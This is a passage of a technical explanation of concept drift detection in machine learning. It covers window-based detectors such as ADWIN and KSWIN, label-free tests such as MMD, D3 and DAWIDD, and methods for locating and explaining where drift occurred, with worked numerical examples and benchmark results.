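Bifet and Gavaldà give two guarantees for each step. If the expected value has been constant throughout the window, ADWIN cuts the window with probability at most δ. If the expected values on the two sides of some split differ by more than 2 · ε_cut, ADWIN drops at least the older side with probability at least 1 − δ. In the example, the second guarantee applies only to differences above 0.34. A true difference of 0.25 would usually cause a cut, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

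A limit of 0.002 per step still permits 20 false alarms in 10,000 steps. The actual number should be much lower, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variance and neighbouring splits mostly repeat the same test.

Komiyama, Fouché and Honda (2021), in *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, also point out a gap in the original proof. It treats the window's length as fixed, but the length depends on the data through earlier cuts. Their own analysis covers every window that could arise in a stream of T examples. With a slightly different threshold and δ = 1/T³, the chance of any false cut in a stable stream is at most 2/T. For T = 10,000 this bound is 0.0002, but the means of two halves of 500 examples each would have to differ by 0.33 to trigger a cut.

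Komiyama and colleagues also bound the error of ADWIN's estimate. When c examples have arrived since the last jump, the error is at most on the order of 1/√c, ignoring logarithmic factors, whatever the size of the jump. A large jump causes a cut, and a jump too small to cause one adds little error when old and new examples stay mixed. A missed alarm therefore matters less for keeping an estimate accurate than for monitoring.

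#### The variance-based form

Because the Hoeffding threshold is needlessly high when errors are rare, Bifet and Gavaldà suggest a second threshold for practical use, which includes the observed variance σ² of the values in the window:

ε_cut = √( (2/m) · σ² · ln(2n/δ) ) + (2/(3m)) · ln(2n/δ)

The first term is a multiple of the standard deviation, as in DDM. The second matters mainly when one part of the split is short. For two halves of 500 and an overall error rate of 10%, σ² is 0.09 and the threshold is 0.14, compared with 0.17 for the Hoeffding form. The threshold falls to 0.08 at an error rate of 2%, but at 50% it is 0.20, which is worse than the Hoeffding form. The guarantee also becomes approximate, because σ² is an estimate.

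#### Compressed buckets

Storing a window of a million values and testing every split each time a new value arrives would be far too slow. A more efficient version of ADWIN groups the values into buckets whose sizes are powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) and stores only summary figures for each bucket, such as the sum of its values.

Suppose the limit is five buckets of each size, the default in Menelaus. The first five values each get their own bucket. When the sixth arrives, ADWIN merges the two oldest into a bucket of two. Once there are six buckets of two, it merges the two oldest of those into a bucket of four, and so on, so older values end up in larger buckets. Each extra bucket size doubles the capacity, so a million values need at most 90 buckets, and memory grows with the logarithm of the window's length.

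Storing the window in buckets makes ADWIN less precise about when a change began, because it can cut only between buckets. In this scheme, the buckets around 300 examples back hold 32 or 64 values each, so a cut there may keep some examples from before the change or discard some from after it.

Fewer possible cuts also mean fewer chances of a false alarm, so common implementations replace n with ln n inside the logarithm of the variance-based threshold. For two halves of 500 at a 10% error rate, this lowers the threshold from 0.14 to 0.10. The next table applies both forms to the jump from 10% to 30%, with δ = 0.002 and the expected number of mistakes.

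| Stable examples before the jump | DDM | ADWIN, Hoeffding form | ADWIN, variance-based form with ln n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 100 | about 225 | about 110 |
| 10,000 | about 300 | about 215 | about 95 |

As with HDDM, a long history slightly helps ADWIN, which can place the split exactly where the jump occurred. Menelaus adds a short delay because it runs the test only once every 32 examples by default.

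The test responds to falls in error as well as rises, so an improving learner can trigger cuts. Dropping records of old mistakes is reasonable when estimating the current error rate, but improvement should not set off an alarm to retrain. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) argue in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* that only significant increases in error should raise an alarm.

### SEED, KSWIN and OPTWIN

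Three later detectors also compare parts of a window but test for change differently. SEED groups the stream into blocks and merges neighbouring blocks with similar averages, because a change is unlikely to lie between them. This leaves fewer splits to test.

KSWIN compares whole distributions instead of averages. It uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of an older and a newer sample. In the form that Khan and Sadaoui give, the alarm threshold is √(−ln(α)/n) for two samples of n values. With n = 30 and α = 0.01, the gap must exceed 0.39. For errors recorded as 0 or 1, this distance is the difference between the two error rates, so comparing distributions adds nothing to comparing averages. When the signal takes many values, KSWIN can detect changes that leave the average the same, such as a forecasting model's errors becoming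 more spread out.

Dalle Lucca Tosi and Theobald (2023) designed OPTWIN to reduce false alarms, because they judged that existing detectors rarely miss drift but too often report it where there is none. OPTWIN calculates a single best split from the length of the window instead of searching through every possible split. It then tests whether the two parts differ in average or standard deviation, so it can also respond when errors become more variable.

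### Why slow drift is hard for every window

Slow drift, unlike a sudden jump, leaves no clear boundary between old and new data. Suppose an error rate rises steadily from 10% to 30% over 20,000 examples, or by 0.00001 per example. Two adjacent windows of 50 examples then differ by 0.0005 on average, while chance alone produces differences with a standard deviation of about 0.06. Two adjacent windows of 5,000 examples differ by 0.05 on average, which is easy to distinguish from chance variation of about 0.007. But together they span half of the drift, so neither window represents a single concept.

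ADWIN can let its window grow until the difference becomes visible. If the window contains n examples from the drift, the two sides of any split differ by b · n/2 on average, and the threshold is lowest for a split in the middle. Setting the difference equal to the Hoeffding threshold gives

n = 2 · (ln(4n/δ))^(1/3) · b^(−2/3)

For b = 0.00001 and δ = 0.002, this is about 11,000 examples. By then the error rate has risen to 21%, while the average over the window is still 15.5%. After a cut in the middle, the window again contains thousands of examples from different stages of the drift, and the process repeats.

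Komiyama and colleagues also derive that the window grows as b^(−2/3), and they show that the estimate's typical error is of order b^(1/3). If drift is a thousand times slower, the window grows about a hundred times longer, but the estimate is only about ten times more accurate. Other kinds of detector also have trouble with gradual drift. The ten that Iovine and colleagues tested generally did worse on it than on abrupt drift.

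A fixed reference window can detect gradual drift that sliding windows miss. Two adjacent windows of 500 examples that slide along together will differ by only 0.005 throughout this drift, so a threshold of 0.17 will never detect it. If the older window stays at the start of the drift, the difference accumulates and passes 0.17 after about 17,500 examples. However, the reference has to come from a period that the user still regards as normal, and any chance error in it affects every later comparison. Some researchers argue that drift detection is an ill-posed problem because the choice of windows affects which changes can be detected.

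## Detecting drift when labels are late or missing

Every detector that counts mistakes has to wait for the true labels. A bank that makes three-year loans may not know for three years whether it was right to approve one. *Concept drift detection in delayed and partially labeled data streams* (Alencar, Weigert Cassales and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes delayed labeling, in which labels arrive some time after the prediction, from partial labeling, in which some examples never get a label.

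Delayed labels postpone every alarm, and partial labelling multiplies the detection delay. CUSUM needed about 130 labelled examples in the earlier case. If only one example in twenty gets a label, those 130 are spread over about 2,600 examples of the stream. The labelled examples may also be unrepresentative. The bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid, so it can't count how often it wrongly turned someone down.

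The inputs are available immediately. Most label-free detectors therefore look for a change in P(X).

### Comparing an old sample with a new one

In their 2023 survey, Hinder and colleagues describe these detectors as variations on one scheme:

1. Choose a reference sample from the past and a current sample.
2. Describe each sample, for example with a histogram.
3. Measure how far apart the two descriptions are.
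4. Calibrate that difference against what chance alone would produce.

The first step involves the same choice of windows as before. For the last step, a permutation test works with almost any measure of difference. It pools the two samples, repeatedly splits the pool at random into two groups of the original sizes, and measures the difference between the groups each time. If 20 of 2,500 random splits give a difference at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is 0.008, so a difference this large would be rare without drift.

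Random splitting also assumes that the examples are independent. With daily temperatures, for example, two adjacent weeks usually differ more than two random groups of days from the same 14 days, so a permutation test will raise too many false alarms.

### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for single features

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which KSWIN applies to a learner's errors, can also compare two samples of an input feature. Suppose 60% of a bank's past applicants earned less than £30,000, compared with 40% of recent ones. The gap between the two cumulative distributions at that income is 0.2, and the test uses the largest gap at any income. With large samples and no drift, the largest gap follows a known distribution whatever the feature is, so the test needs no random splits.

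With many features, the usual approach is to test each one separately, but each added test raises the risk of a false alarm. If 50 independent features each have a 1% risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one is 39%. To keep the overall risk to 1%, the Bonferroni correction divides it by the number of features, which leaves 0.02% for each test. For two samples of 100 examples, the threshold formula given for KSWIN then requires a gap of 0.29 instead of 0.21, so small changes are harder to detect.

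Testing each feature separately also misses changes in how features relate to each other. For example, two sensors on a machine might each read +1 half the time and −1 half the time, with readings that always match before a fault and always differ after it. Neither sensor's distribution changes, so testing them separately detects nothing.

### Maximum mean discrepancy for many features

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares all the features together. It considers a large class of functions f that turn an example into a number, and finds the one whose average differs most between the old distribution P and the new distribution Q:

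MMD(P, Q) = max |E_P[f(X)] − E_Q[f(Y)]|, over all f with ‖f‖ ≤ 1

The condition ‖f‖ ≤ 1 limits the size of the functions, since otherwise multiplying f by a large number would make any difference look large. In practice nobody has to search for the best function. A kernel k, which measures how similar two examples are, gives the answer directly. If x and x′ are old examples and y and y′ are new ones, then

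MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

This is the average similarity within the old sample plus the average similarity within the new sample, minus twice the average similarity between the two. If the distributions are the same, examples are as similar across the samples as within them, so the terms cancel apart from chance variation.

A common kernel is exp(−d²/c), where d is the distance between two examples and c sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With c = 4, the two sensors' possible readings before the fault, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), have a squared distance of 8 and a similarity of 0.14. Each reading has a similarity of 1 to itself, so the average similarity is 0.57 within the old sample, and also within the new one. Every old reading has a squared distance of 4 from every new one, which gives a similarity of 0.37. MMD² is therefore 0.57 + 0.57 −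 2 · 0.37 = 0.40, which shows a clear difference that the single-feature tests missed.

The result depends on the kernel. With c = 400, all the readings look nearly identical, and MMD² falls to 0.0001. A fixed threshold would therefore be meaningless. Hinder and colleagues instead calibrate MMD with 2,500 random splits. MMD works for any data with a suitable kernel, including text such as a language model's output.

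### D3: a classifier that separates old from new

*A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* (Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues, 2024) describes the Discriminative Drift Detector, or D3, which trains a classifier to tell old data from new. D3 marks every example in the reference window as "old" and every one in the recent window as "new", trains the classifier on part of this data, and tests it on the rest. Without drift, the classifier performs no better than chance. If its performance exceeds a set threshold, D3 raises an alarm and discards the old data.

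By default, D3 uses logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, and measures its performance by the AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen new example a higher score for being new than a randomly chosen old one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

Lukats and colleagues tried AUC thresholds of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. How often the AUC passes such a threshold by chance depends on the window size. With 50 old and 50 new test examples, chance variation in the AUC has a standard deviation of about 0.06, so roughly one test in 25 will pass 0.6 without any drift. With 500 of each, the standard deviation is about 0.02, and an AUC of 0.6 is strong evidence of drift.

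D3 can only detect changes that its classifier can learn. Logistic regression adds up a separate contribution from each sensor, so it can't distinguish agreement from disagreement and its AUC stays at 0.5. A nearest-neighbour classifier would separate the two periods perfectly. Researchers also train a related classifier to predict when each example arrived, and use it to find where in the data a drift occurred.

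### DAWIDD: testing whether data depends on time

Any method that splits the data in two can split it in the wrong place. Suppose a stream has 100 examples of concept A, then 100 of B, then 100 of A again. If the split falls in the middle, each half contains 100 examples of A and 50 of B, and no two-sample test will find a difference.

DAWIDD, which Hinder, Artelt and Hammer published in 2020, needs no split. It relies on the theorem that drift is absent exactly when data and time are independent. The detector attaches a time to each example in a window, or just its position in the stream, and tests the two for independence. The test searches for a function g of the data and a function f of time that vary together as strongly as possible:

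max cov(f(T), g(X))

DAWIDD also uses kernels instead of the search. One table records how similar each pair of examples is, and another records how close each pair is in time. If pairs that are close in time also tend to be more alike, the data depends on time. DAWIDD shuffles the times to estimate how strong this association could be by chance. In the A-B-A stream, the examples of B are alike and close together in time, so the association is strong.

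DAWIDD can also handle gradual and recurring drift, but Hinder and colleagues note that this generality means it usually needs more data to reach the same certainty.

### IBDD: comparing windows cell by cell

The Image-Based Drift Detector (IBDD) uses simpler arithmetic. It treats each window as a table with one row per example and one column per feature, like the pixels of an image. It then averages the squared differences between corresponding cells in the reference window and the recent one. To find the normal range, it repeats the calculation with shuffled copies of the reference window. It raises an alarm when the result for recent data is more than two standard deviations outside that range.

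For one feature and independent examples, the expected squared difference is

variance of old values + variance of new values + (difference in means)²

IBDD can therefore detect a change in a feature's average or spread. It can't detect the sensor fault, because the formula has no term for how two features vary together.

### How well the tests detect changes in the inputs

Hinder and colleagues compared several of these methods on artificial streams of 750 examples. By default, each stream had one abrupt drift that affected two of its five features. They ran each setting 500 times and gave most of the detectors blocks of 150 or 250 examples. They measured how well the detectors' scores separated blocks with drift from blocks without it.

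The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and D3 with logistic regression did little better than chance when the drift changed only the relation between two features. DAWIDD came second or third on all three datasets when drift was weak. ShapeDD mostly gave the best results among the methods that process a stream as it arrives. It calculates MMD between two adjacent sliding windows, looks for the rise and fall that an abrupt drift produces, and runs the full MMD test at that point. ShapeDD and plain MMD use the same test, so the improvement comes from choosing a better point to split the data.

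Adding features that did not drift made every method worse. MMD and D3 missed more drifts, while the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test produced more false alarms because having more features made it more likely that one would appear to drift by chance.

These streams were short and simple. To get evidence from real data, Lukats and colleagues started with 61 publications on label-free detection, of which only ten described a suitable algorithm in enough detail to implement. They tested seven of these algorithms on 11 real-world streams, trying many settings for each.

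Only one stream had both stable periods and drifts at known times. It contains 52,848 sensor measurements of insects' wingbeats in a trap, with five abrupt drifts caused by changes in temperature. The score for this stream, the "mean time ratio", is the average time between false alarms divided by the average detection delay, multiplied by the share of drifts detected. The table shows the best setting for four of the detectors. BNDM tests each feature separately, and SPLL groups the old data into clusters and measures how poorly new data fits them.

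| Detector | Mean time ratio | Examples between false alarms | Detection delay in examples | Drifts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | 104.6 | 20,664 | 92 | 60% |
| BNDM | 33.7 | 4,927 | 146 | none |
| SPLL | 31.2 | 5,185 | 133 | 20% |
| IBDD | 7.0 | 2,451 | 211 | 40% |

D3 has by far the best ratio, but it missed three of the five drifts. An operator who can't risk missing a change would do better with BNDM, despite its more frequent false alarms. All these figures are optimistic, because Lukats and colleagues picked the best settings after seeing the results. A user can't tune a detector this way on a new stream, because they don't know when its drifts occur.

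On the other streams, they had to judge detectors indirectly, by the accuracy of a decision tree that restarted after each alarm. IBDD achieved the highest accuracy on five of the 11 streams, but it was among the worst on the insect stream by mean time ratio. It could raise alarms more often than the other detectors, and more frequent retraining improved accuracy up to a point, whether or not the alarms were correct.

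### Monitoring the deployed model

A test on all the inputs can raise an alarm when the only features that changed are ones the deployed model barely uses. *STUDD* (2021) proposes a signal that depends on the model itself. A second model, the "student", learns to reproduce the predictions of the deployed model, the "teacher". Once both are running, the detector counts how often their predictions differ.

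If a student model trained to imitate a teacher disagrees with it on 2% of familiar inputs, and the rate then rises to 10%, the student is probably receiving inputs unlike those it was trained on. These inputs may be unfamiliar to the teacher too. Recording each disagreement as 1 and each agreement as 0 produces a series that any of the error-rate detectors can monitor without true labels. But the disagreement rate only measures how well the student imitates the teacher. It can rise while the teacher is still right, and it can stay low while both models make the same mistakes.

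PUDD, the detector in *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty*, tracks how much probability the model gives to wrong answers. For an example x with true class y, its index is

u = 1 − (probability that the model gives to class y)

If the model gives the true class a probability of 0.95, the index is 0.05. If that probability falls to 0.55 in a two-class problem, the prediction is still correct but the index rises to 0.45. PUDD sorts correct predictions into bins by their index, puts all mistakes in a separate bin, and uses a chi-square test to compare the counts before and after each possible cut in the stream.

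| Per 500 examples | Correct and confident | Correct but uncertain | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 400 | 50 | 50 |
| After | 300 | 150 | 50 |

The error rate is 10% in both periods, but the chi-square statistic is 64, and a value this large would occur by chance about once in 10¹⁴ tests. PUDD would raise an alarm even at the strictest threshold in the paper, a p-value of 0.00001.

Experiments compared PUDD with seven older detectors, using three classifiers and eight datasets. When the classifiers trained continuously, some version of PUDD gave the highest accuracy in 17 of the 24 combinations of classifier and dataset. This somewhat overstates its advantage, because PUDD was tested at three thresholds and so had three chances to come first in each combination.

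Calculating PUDD's index requires the true class, so PUDD, like DDM, can't detect drift until labels arrive. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) nevertheless lists it with STUDD among methods that aim to work around a shortage of labels. Once labels are available, the index may give an earlier warning than the error rate.

### Real drift that leaves the inputs unchanged

Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict from patients' readings whether doctors will diagnose high blood pressure. A new guideline then lowers the threshold for a diagnosis from 140 to 130. If 15% of patients have readings between the two, their correct label changes. The mix of patients and readings stays the same, so P(X) is unchanged and only P(Y|X) changes.

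No test on the inputs alone can detect a change in P(Y|X) that leaves P(X) the same. A label-free detector calculates its score from the inputs, so for independent examples the score's distribution depends only on P(X). If P(X) doesn't change, an alarm is as likely after the drift as before it. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate will still have a 1% chance of raising an alarm, however much data it uses. The same is true of STUDD, because its student and teacher both predict from the inputs. Lukats and colleagues found most standard generators of artificial streams unsuitable for their benchmark because the generators change only the rule that assigns the labels.

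Many real drifts do leave a trace in the inputs. For two classes,

P(X) = P(spam) · P(X | spam) + P(not spam) · P(X | not spam)

If spam becomes more common or starts to look different, P(X) will usually change too. Suppose the word "lottery" appears in 50% of spam and 1% of other mail. If spam grows from 20% to 40% of all mail, the share of messages with this word rises from 10.8% to 20.6%. A label-free test can detect that rise, but it can't show whether the rule for labelling messages has changed.

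The seriousness of this limitation depends on whether real or virtual drift does more harm in practice. Hinder, Brinkrolf and colleagues compared the two in *Real vs. Virtual Drift* (2026), using five artificial and five real-world data sources. They trained five types of model on 400 examples and tested them on batches of 200 with no drift, only real drift or only virtual drift, with 500 repetitions. On the artificial data, real drift was more harmful. On the real-world data, both effects were weaker, and virtual drift tended to lower performance slightly more often than real drift, except for support vector machines.

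This suggests that changes in the inputs are well worth detecting. However, Hinder, Brinkrolf and colleagues separated the two kinds of drift in the real-world data by having a random forest learn each period's labelling rule and then generate new labels, so the comparison left out any real drift too subtle for the forest to learn. They partly made up for this by adding artificial label changes. The average harm across ten data sources is also a poor guide for the hospital, whose drift is all of the undetectable kind.

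### Using the labels that do arrive

Even when labels arrive, a change in the error rate is hard to interpret. Hinder and colleagues (2022) proved that a rise in a well-trained model's error corresponds to a need for retraining if the lowest achievable error stays constant, which it did not for the spam filter before Christmas.

In their experiments with 11 datasets and eight types of model, repeated 1,000 times, real and virtual drift each reduced accuracy in almost every combination, so a rise in error doesn't show which kind has occurred.

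When late labels arrive, MMD and DAWIDD can also treat the label as one more feature and test for changes in P(X,Y). In the factory example, a test on parts and labels together can detect that the share of parts that were both scratched and faulty rose from 1% to 6%. This test also responds to virtual drift, so isolating real drift requires comparing the labels of similar inputs at different times.

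A small random sample of fresh labels can be enough to detect a large change. Suppose the hospital's model used to be wrong for 5% of patients, none of them with readings between 130 and 140. After the new guideline, it is wrong for 20%. If doctors check 100 randomly chosen patients, they will find about 20 mistakes instead of the usual 5, a rise of nearly seven standard deviations.

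## Finding and explaining what changed

An alarm from any of these detectors means only that something has probably changed. A water company engineer who gets one still doesn't know whether a pipe has burst, a sensor has failed or the school holidays have begun. In the second part of their survey, Hinder and colleagues divide monitoring into five questions: whether drift has occurred, when, how much, where, and what happened. Detectors deal with the first two. Knowing where the drift is can also save data, because if it affects only 5% of the inputs, a learner can discard the old examples in that region and keep the rest.

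### How large a drift is

Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, define four quantities in terms of a distance D(t, u) between the distributions at times t and u:

- **Magnitude** is D(t, u), the distance between the distributions at the start and end of the drift.
- **Duration** is u − t.
- **Path length** is the total distance the distribution travels on the way. To calculate it, divide the period into n equal steps, add up the distances for all the steps, and let n grow without limit.
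- **Rate** is the distance travelled per unit of time at a given moment. Its average is the path length divided by the duration.

The choice of distance is open. Webb, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Concept Drift*, use the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap:

D(t, u) = ½ · Σ |P_t(z) − P_u(z)|, summed over all possible values z

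Before Christmas, the shares of the spam filter's three kinds of mail changed by 20, 30 and 10 percentage points, so the magnitude of this virtual drift was ½ · (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.3. If the old mix returns in January, the magnitude over the whole period is 0, but the path length is at least 0.6. Path length is hard to estimate because chance differences between days add up. If a filter receives 1,000 messages a day and each has a 30% chance of being a newsletter, the share of newsletters differs from the previous day's by about 1.6 points on average. Over 60 days, these differences give an estimated path length of nearly 1, although the true path length is 0.

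To measure real drift, Webb and colleagues calculate the distance between the old and new label probabilities for each input, then average these distances, weighting each input by its share of the data. When the owner changed their mind about newsletters, the probability of spam rose from 10% to 90% for 30% of the mail, so the drift's magnitude was 0.8 · 0.3 = 0.24. Magnitude is a poor guide to how urgently a model needs retraining, because the virtual drift had a larger magnitude, 0.3, but only the real drift made the filter's rule wrong.

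A single figure also becomes less informative as the number of features grows. Webb and colleagues prove that adding a feature never lowers the total variation. If independent yes/no features each go from 50% to 55% "yes", the total variation is 0.05 for one feature, about 0.38 for 100 and about 0.89 for 1,000.

They therefore recommend "concept drift maps", which show the magnitude of drift separately for single features and small groups of features. For the New South Wales electricity data, they compared the 30 days before each date with the 30 days after it. Drift in the inputs jumped on 2 May 1997, when a trial market began letting several states trade power. The map shows that the jump came from three of the five features, which had been constant until then: the price in Victoria, demand in Victoria, and power transfers between the two states. In airline data, the time of day contributed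 most to drift from one day to the next, but airports and flight lengths changed most from week to week.

### The drift locus

Features are only one way to say where a drift lies. Another is to identify the affected part of the input space. Hinder and colleagues define a drift locus as a region L that meets two conditions:

- Among the examples outside L, the distribution stays the same over time.
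- The share of all examples that fall inside L also stays the same.

The minimal drift locus is the one that every other drift locus contains. In all practically relevant cases there is exactly one, and it is empty if and only if there is no drift.

Because of the second condition, the locus can be much larger than the part of the data that an observer would name as the cause. Suppose newsletters rise from 30% to 44% of the mail, while personal notes fall from 50% to 40% and lottery offers from 20% to 16%. A region containing only newsletters meets the first condition, because five in seven of the other messages are still personal notes. But it fails the second, and since every kind of mail has changed its share, the minimal locus is the whole inbox.

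For real drift, the locus has to cover inputs together with their labels. With the hospital's new guideline, the locus is patients with readings between 130 and 140. If people change how they judge honesty, the locus might contain only white lies.

The locus is also the set of examples x for which P(T | X = x) differs from P(T), where T is time, and most methods for finding the locus use this description. If half of the data is old and half is new, an example outside the locus is equally likely to come from either period, while an example inside it is more likely to come from one than the other.

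### Why overall error hides local drift

Suppose a courier company uses a model to predict which parcels will arrive late. The model is wrong about 10% of parcels in every region. Then a ferry timetable changes, and the error rate rises to 30% for parcels to the islands, which make up 5% of all parcels.

| | Parcels in each period | Mistakes before | Mistakes after | Size of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
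| All parcels | 2,000 | 200 | 220 | 1.0 standard deviations |
| Parcels to the islands | 100 | 10 | 30 | 3.5 standard deviations |

Chance could easily explain the overall rise, but not the rise for the islands. But if the company has no reason to suspect the islands, it has to test every region. With 20 regions of equal size, the Bonferroni correction lowers the permitted risk of a false alarm in each from 1% to 0.05%. This requires a rise of 3.3 standard deviations, which the islands still meet.

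Smaller regions would make the test worse at detecting the change. With 200 regions, each would have ten parcels per period, and the islands would cover ten regions. Mistakes in a typical island region would rise from one to three. That is a rise of 1.1 standard deviations, below the corrected threshold of 3.9.

In *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams*, Aguiar and Cano (2023) tested nine error-based detectors on 2,760 artificial streams to see how much the locality of drift matters. They call a drift local if it changes part of a class's distribution and global if it replaces the whole distribution. The learner was a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as examples arrive. With ADWIN, they also tried both retraining the whole tree after an alarm and running a detector on each branch so that only the affected branch was replaced.

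| Drift | Detected by ADWIN | Detected by Page-Hinkley | Accuracy with no detector | Accuracy, whole tree retrained | Accuracy, branch replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One class, local | 22% | 64% | 67% | 50% | 71% |
| One class, global | 39% | 76% | 68% | 53% | 72% |
| Several classes, local | 30% | 71% | 61% | 45% | 65% |
| Several classes, global | 43% | 76% | 59% | 46% | 63% |

Both detectors missed more local drifts than global ones, and over 90% of their alarms were false. EDDM and STEPD detected more than 90% of drifts, but only by raising alarms very often. On streams with no drift, EDDM averaged about 63,000 alarms and STEPD about 4,600.

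DDM detected only about 5% of drifts, but this figure may be misleading. Aguiar and Cano's formula records a correct prediction as 1 and a mistake as 0, the reverse of the coding DDM requires. If their code did the same, DDM was testing for rises in accuracy. ADWIN responds to changes in either direction, so the reversal would not affect its results.

Retraining the whole tree lowered accuracy by 13 to 17 percentage points, and the loss was greatest for local drift in one class. Replacing single branches raised accuracy by about 4 points. Some of the loss must come from false alarms, after which retraining discards a good tree, so the comparison doesn't show how much harm retraining does after a correct alarm.

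### Methods for finding the affected region

#### Dividing the input space into cells

The oldest approach divides the feature space into cells and compares the numbers of old and new examples in each. A kdq-tree makes the cells by halving the range of one feature at a time, stopping when a cell holds too few examples. The method then scores the difference in each cell and uses resampling to estimate how large a score could arise by chance.

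These cuts ignore where the data lies and when it arrived. Cutting each of ten features once would produce 1,024 cells, which leaves an average of about two examples per cell in a sample of 2,000. The tree may have to stop before it reaches the features that matter.

*Learning Unbiased Cluster Descriptors for Interpretable Imbalanced Concept Drift Detection* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents ICD3, which addresses a "masking effect" in which large clusters hide changes in small ones. For example, a virus may evolve in a small group of patients while the much larger group of healthy people stays the same. To form clusters that follow the shape of the data, ICD3 divides the data into many small clusters and merges those that densely populated areas connect. It then trains a separate model to recognise the members of each cluster and checks how well new data fits each model. A small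 cluster therefore counts as much as a large one, and an alarm identifies the cluster that changed. Zhang and colleagues report that ICD3 outperformed existing detectors on 14 benchmark datasets. Because it works without labels, it can't detect real drift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

#### Comparing neighbours

LDD-DIS compares each example with its nearest neighbours instead of using fixed cells. It finds the k most similar examples, divides the number from the example's own period by the number from the other period, and subtracts 1. A new example with 20 new and 20 old neighbours scores 0, and one with 30 new and 10 old neighbours scores 2. Randomly shuffling the period labels shows how far scores stray from 0 by chance. The method's weakness is its measure of similarity, because features unrelated to the drift also affect which examples count as neighbours.

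#### Predicting when an example arrived

A third approach trains a model to predict from an example's features whether it is old or new. D3 uses the same kind of classifier but looks only at its overall performance. For localization, each example gets its own score. If half of the data is new and the model gives an example a probability q of being new, the score is

q · log₂(2q) + (1 − q) · log₂(2(1 − q))

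This is 0 when q is 50%, 0.19 at 75%, 0.53 at 90% and 1 at certainty. The prediction for each example must come from a model that did not train on it, because a model can memorise when its training examples arrived. Repeating the procedure with shuffled times shows which scores are higher than chance would produce.

Hinder and colleagues compared the three approaches on data from a square region that shifted along its diagonal. They measured the AUC, here the probability that an affected example gets a higher score than an unaffected one. The kdq-trees scored only slightly above 0.5, the AUC of random guessing, and LDD-DIS rarely reached 0.6. A random forest that predicted time did best, because it can learn to ignore irrelevant features. Its trees split on one feature at a time, so its performance fell sharply when they rotated the data to make the drift run across several features at once.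 The data was very simple, so these results suggest that localization is hard in general.

#### Testing every example on a common scale

Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2026), in *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions*, trace much of the difficulty to testing groups of examples separately. Groups formed without regard to time match the drift poorly. Fitting the groups to the drift uses up data, because a fair test needs examples that had no part in choosing the groups, and few of those remain for each group. Their method tests each example against all the others instead:

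1. Draw a random sample of the data and train a model on it to predict the period.
2. Take the examples outside the sample. For each one and each period, find the share of the other examples from that period to which the model gave an equal or lower probability of belonging to it. This share is a p-value.
3. Keep the smaller of the example's two p-values.
4. Repeat with many random samples and take the median.

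Suppose the model gives a photograph a 4% probability of being old, and only two of 100 old photographs got a probability that low. Adding 1 to both counts as a small correction gives a p-value of 3/101, or 0.03. The photograph is probably not from the old period, so it probably lies in the drift locus.

Hinder and colleagues tested this on photographs of fish whose heads pointed in opposite directions before and after the drift. They used 500 images, 98 of them affected, because no method beat chance with fewer. The new method did best with decision trees on these images and with a small neural network on two easier image streams, so the choice of model matters.

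Identifying which categories have drifted takes more data than detecting that drift has occurred. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) describes a simulation in which two of five categories drifted. With 500 examples per period, the test for drift was already decisive, but the method identified exactly the right two categories only 61% of the time. With 5,000 examples, it did so 98% of the time.

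#### Finding local real drift with few labels

When labels are scarce, a random sample includes few labels from any small region. If the courier company checks 100 random parcels, only about five will be going to the islands. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) proposes using part of the labelling budget on regions that already look unstable and the rest on regions that have gone a long time without labels. One of its signals is the average of the largest prediction errors. A few large errors in one region can raise this average even if most predictions are accurate.

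### Describing the change to a person

A list of affected examples may mean little to a person. If a camera's lens becomes cloudy, every later image belongs to the locus, and the list contains no hint of the cause. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023), in *Model based Explanations of Concept Drift*, propose explaining the model that predicts time. Their argument uses Bayes' theorem, for a region A and a period W:

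P(X in A | T in W) = P(T in W | X in A) · P(X in A) / P(T in W)

Each of the last two terms involves only the data or only the time, so the dependence between data and time is entirely in P(T in W | X in A), which the model estimates. Existing methods for explaining a classifier can therefore describe the drift, if the model has learned it.

#### Feature importances

Permutation importance measures how much shuffling one feature's values worsens the model's predictions of time. Hinder and colleagues applied a version of this to simulated pressure readings from a water network with two sensor faults. It identified the correct sensors after some delay, although the readings also varied with demand. Importances work best when each feature has a clear meaning, as a sensor does. A list of important pixels would be less useful, and it wouldn't show how the pixels had changed.

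#### Counterfactual examples

A counterfactual is an example similar to the original that the model assigns to the other period. If a zoo replaces its red foxes with grey ones, an explanation could show a picture of a red fox next to the same picture with a grey fox. Hinder and colleagues also tested this on handwritten digits, with 1, 3 and 4 before the drift and 7, 8 and 4 after it. The method correctly treated the 4s as unaffected and tended to pair 1 with 7 and 3 with 8.

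Such pairs are easy to understand, but they can wrongly suggest that a 1 turned into a 7 in this stream. The pairing reflects which digits look alike, and the data would be the same if the 7s had replaced the 3s.

Counterfactuals can help distinguish a change in labels from a movement of the data. *Explaining Concept Drift through the Evolution of Group Counterfactuals* (2025) describes a case in which two groups of examples swap labels. The average features of each class change, but they would also change if the groups had kept their labels but swapped positions. Comparing the old and new models shows which groups they classify differently, but not why. Tracking each group's centre and its counterfactual, the change in features that would alter the model's decision for that group, shows that the groups did not move.

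#### Changes in local attributions

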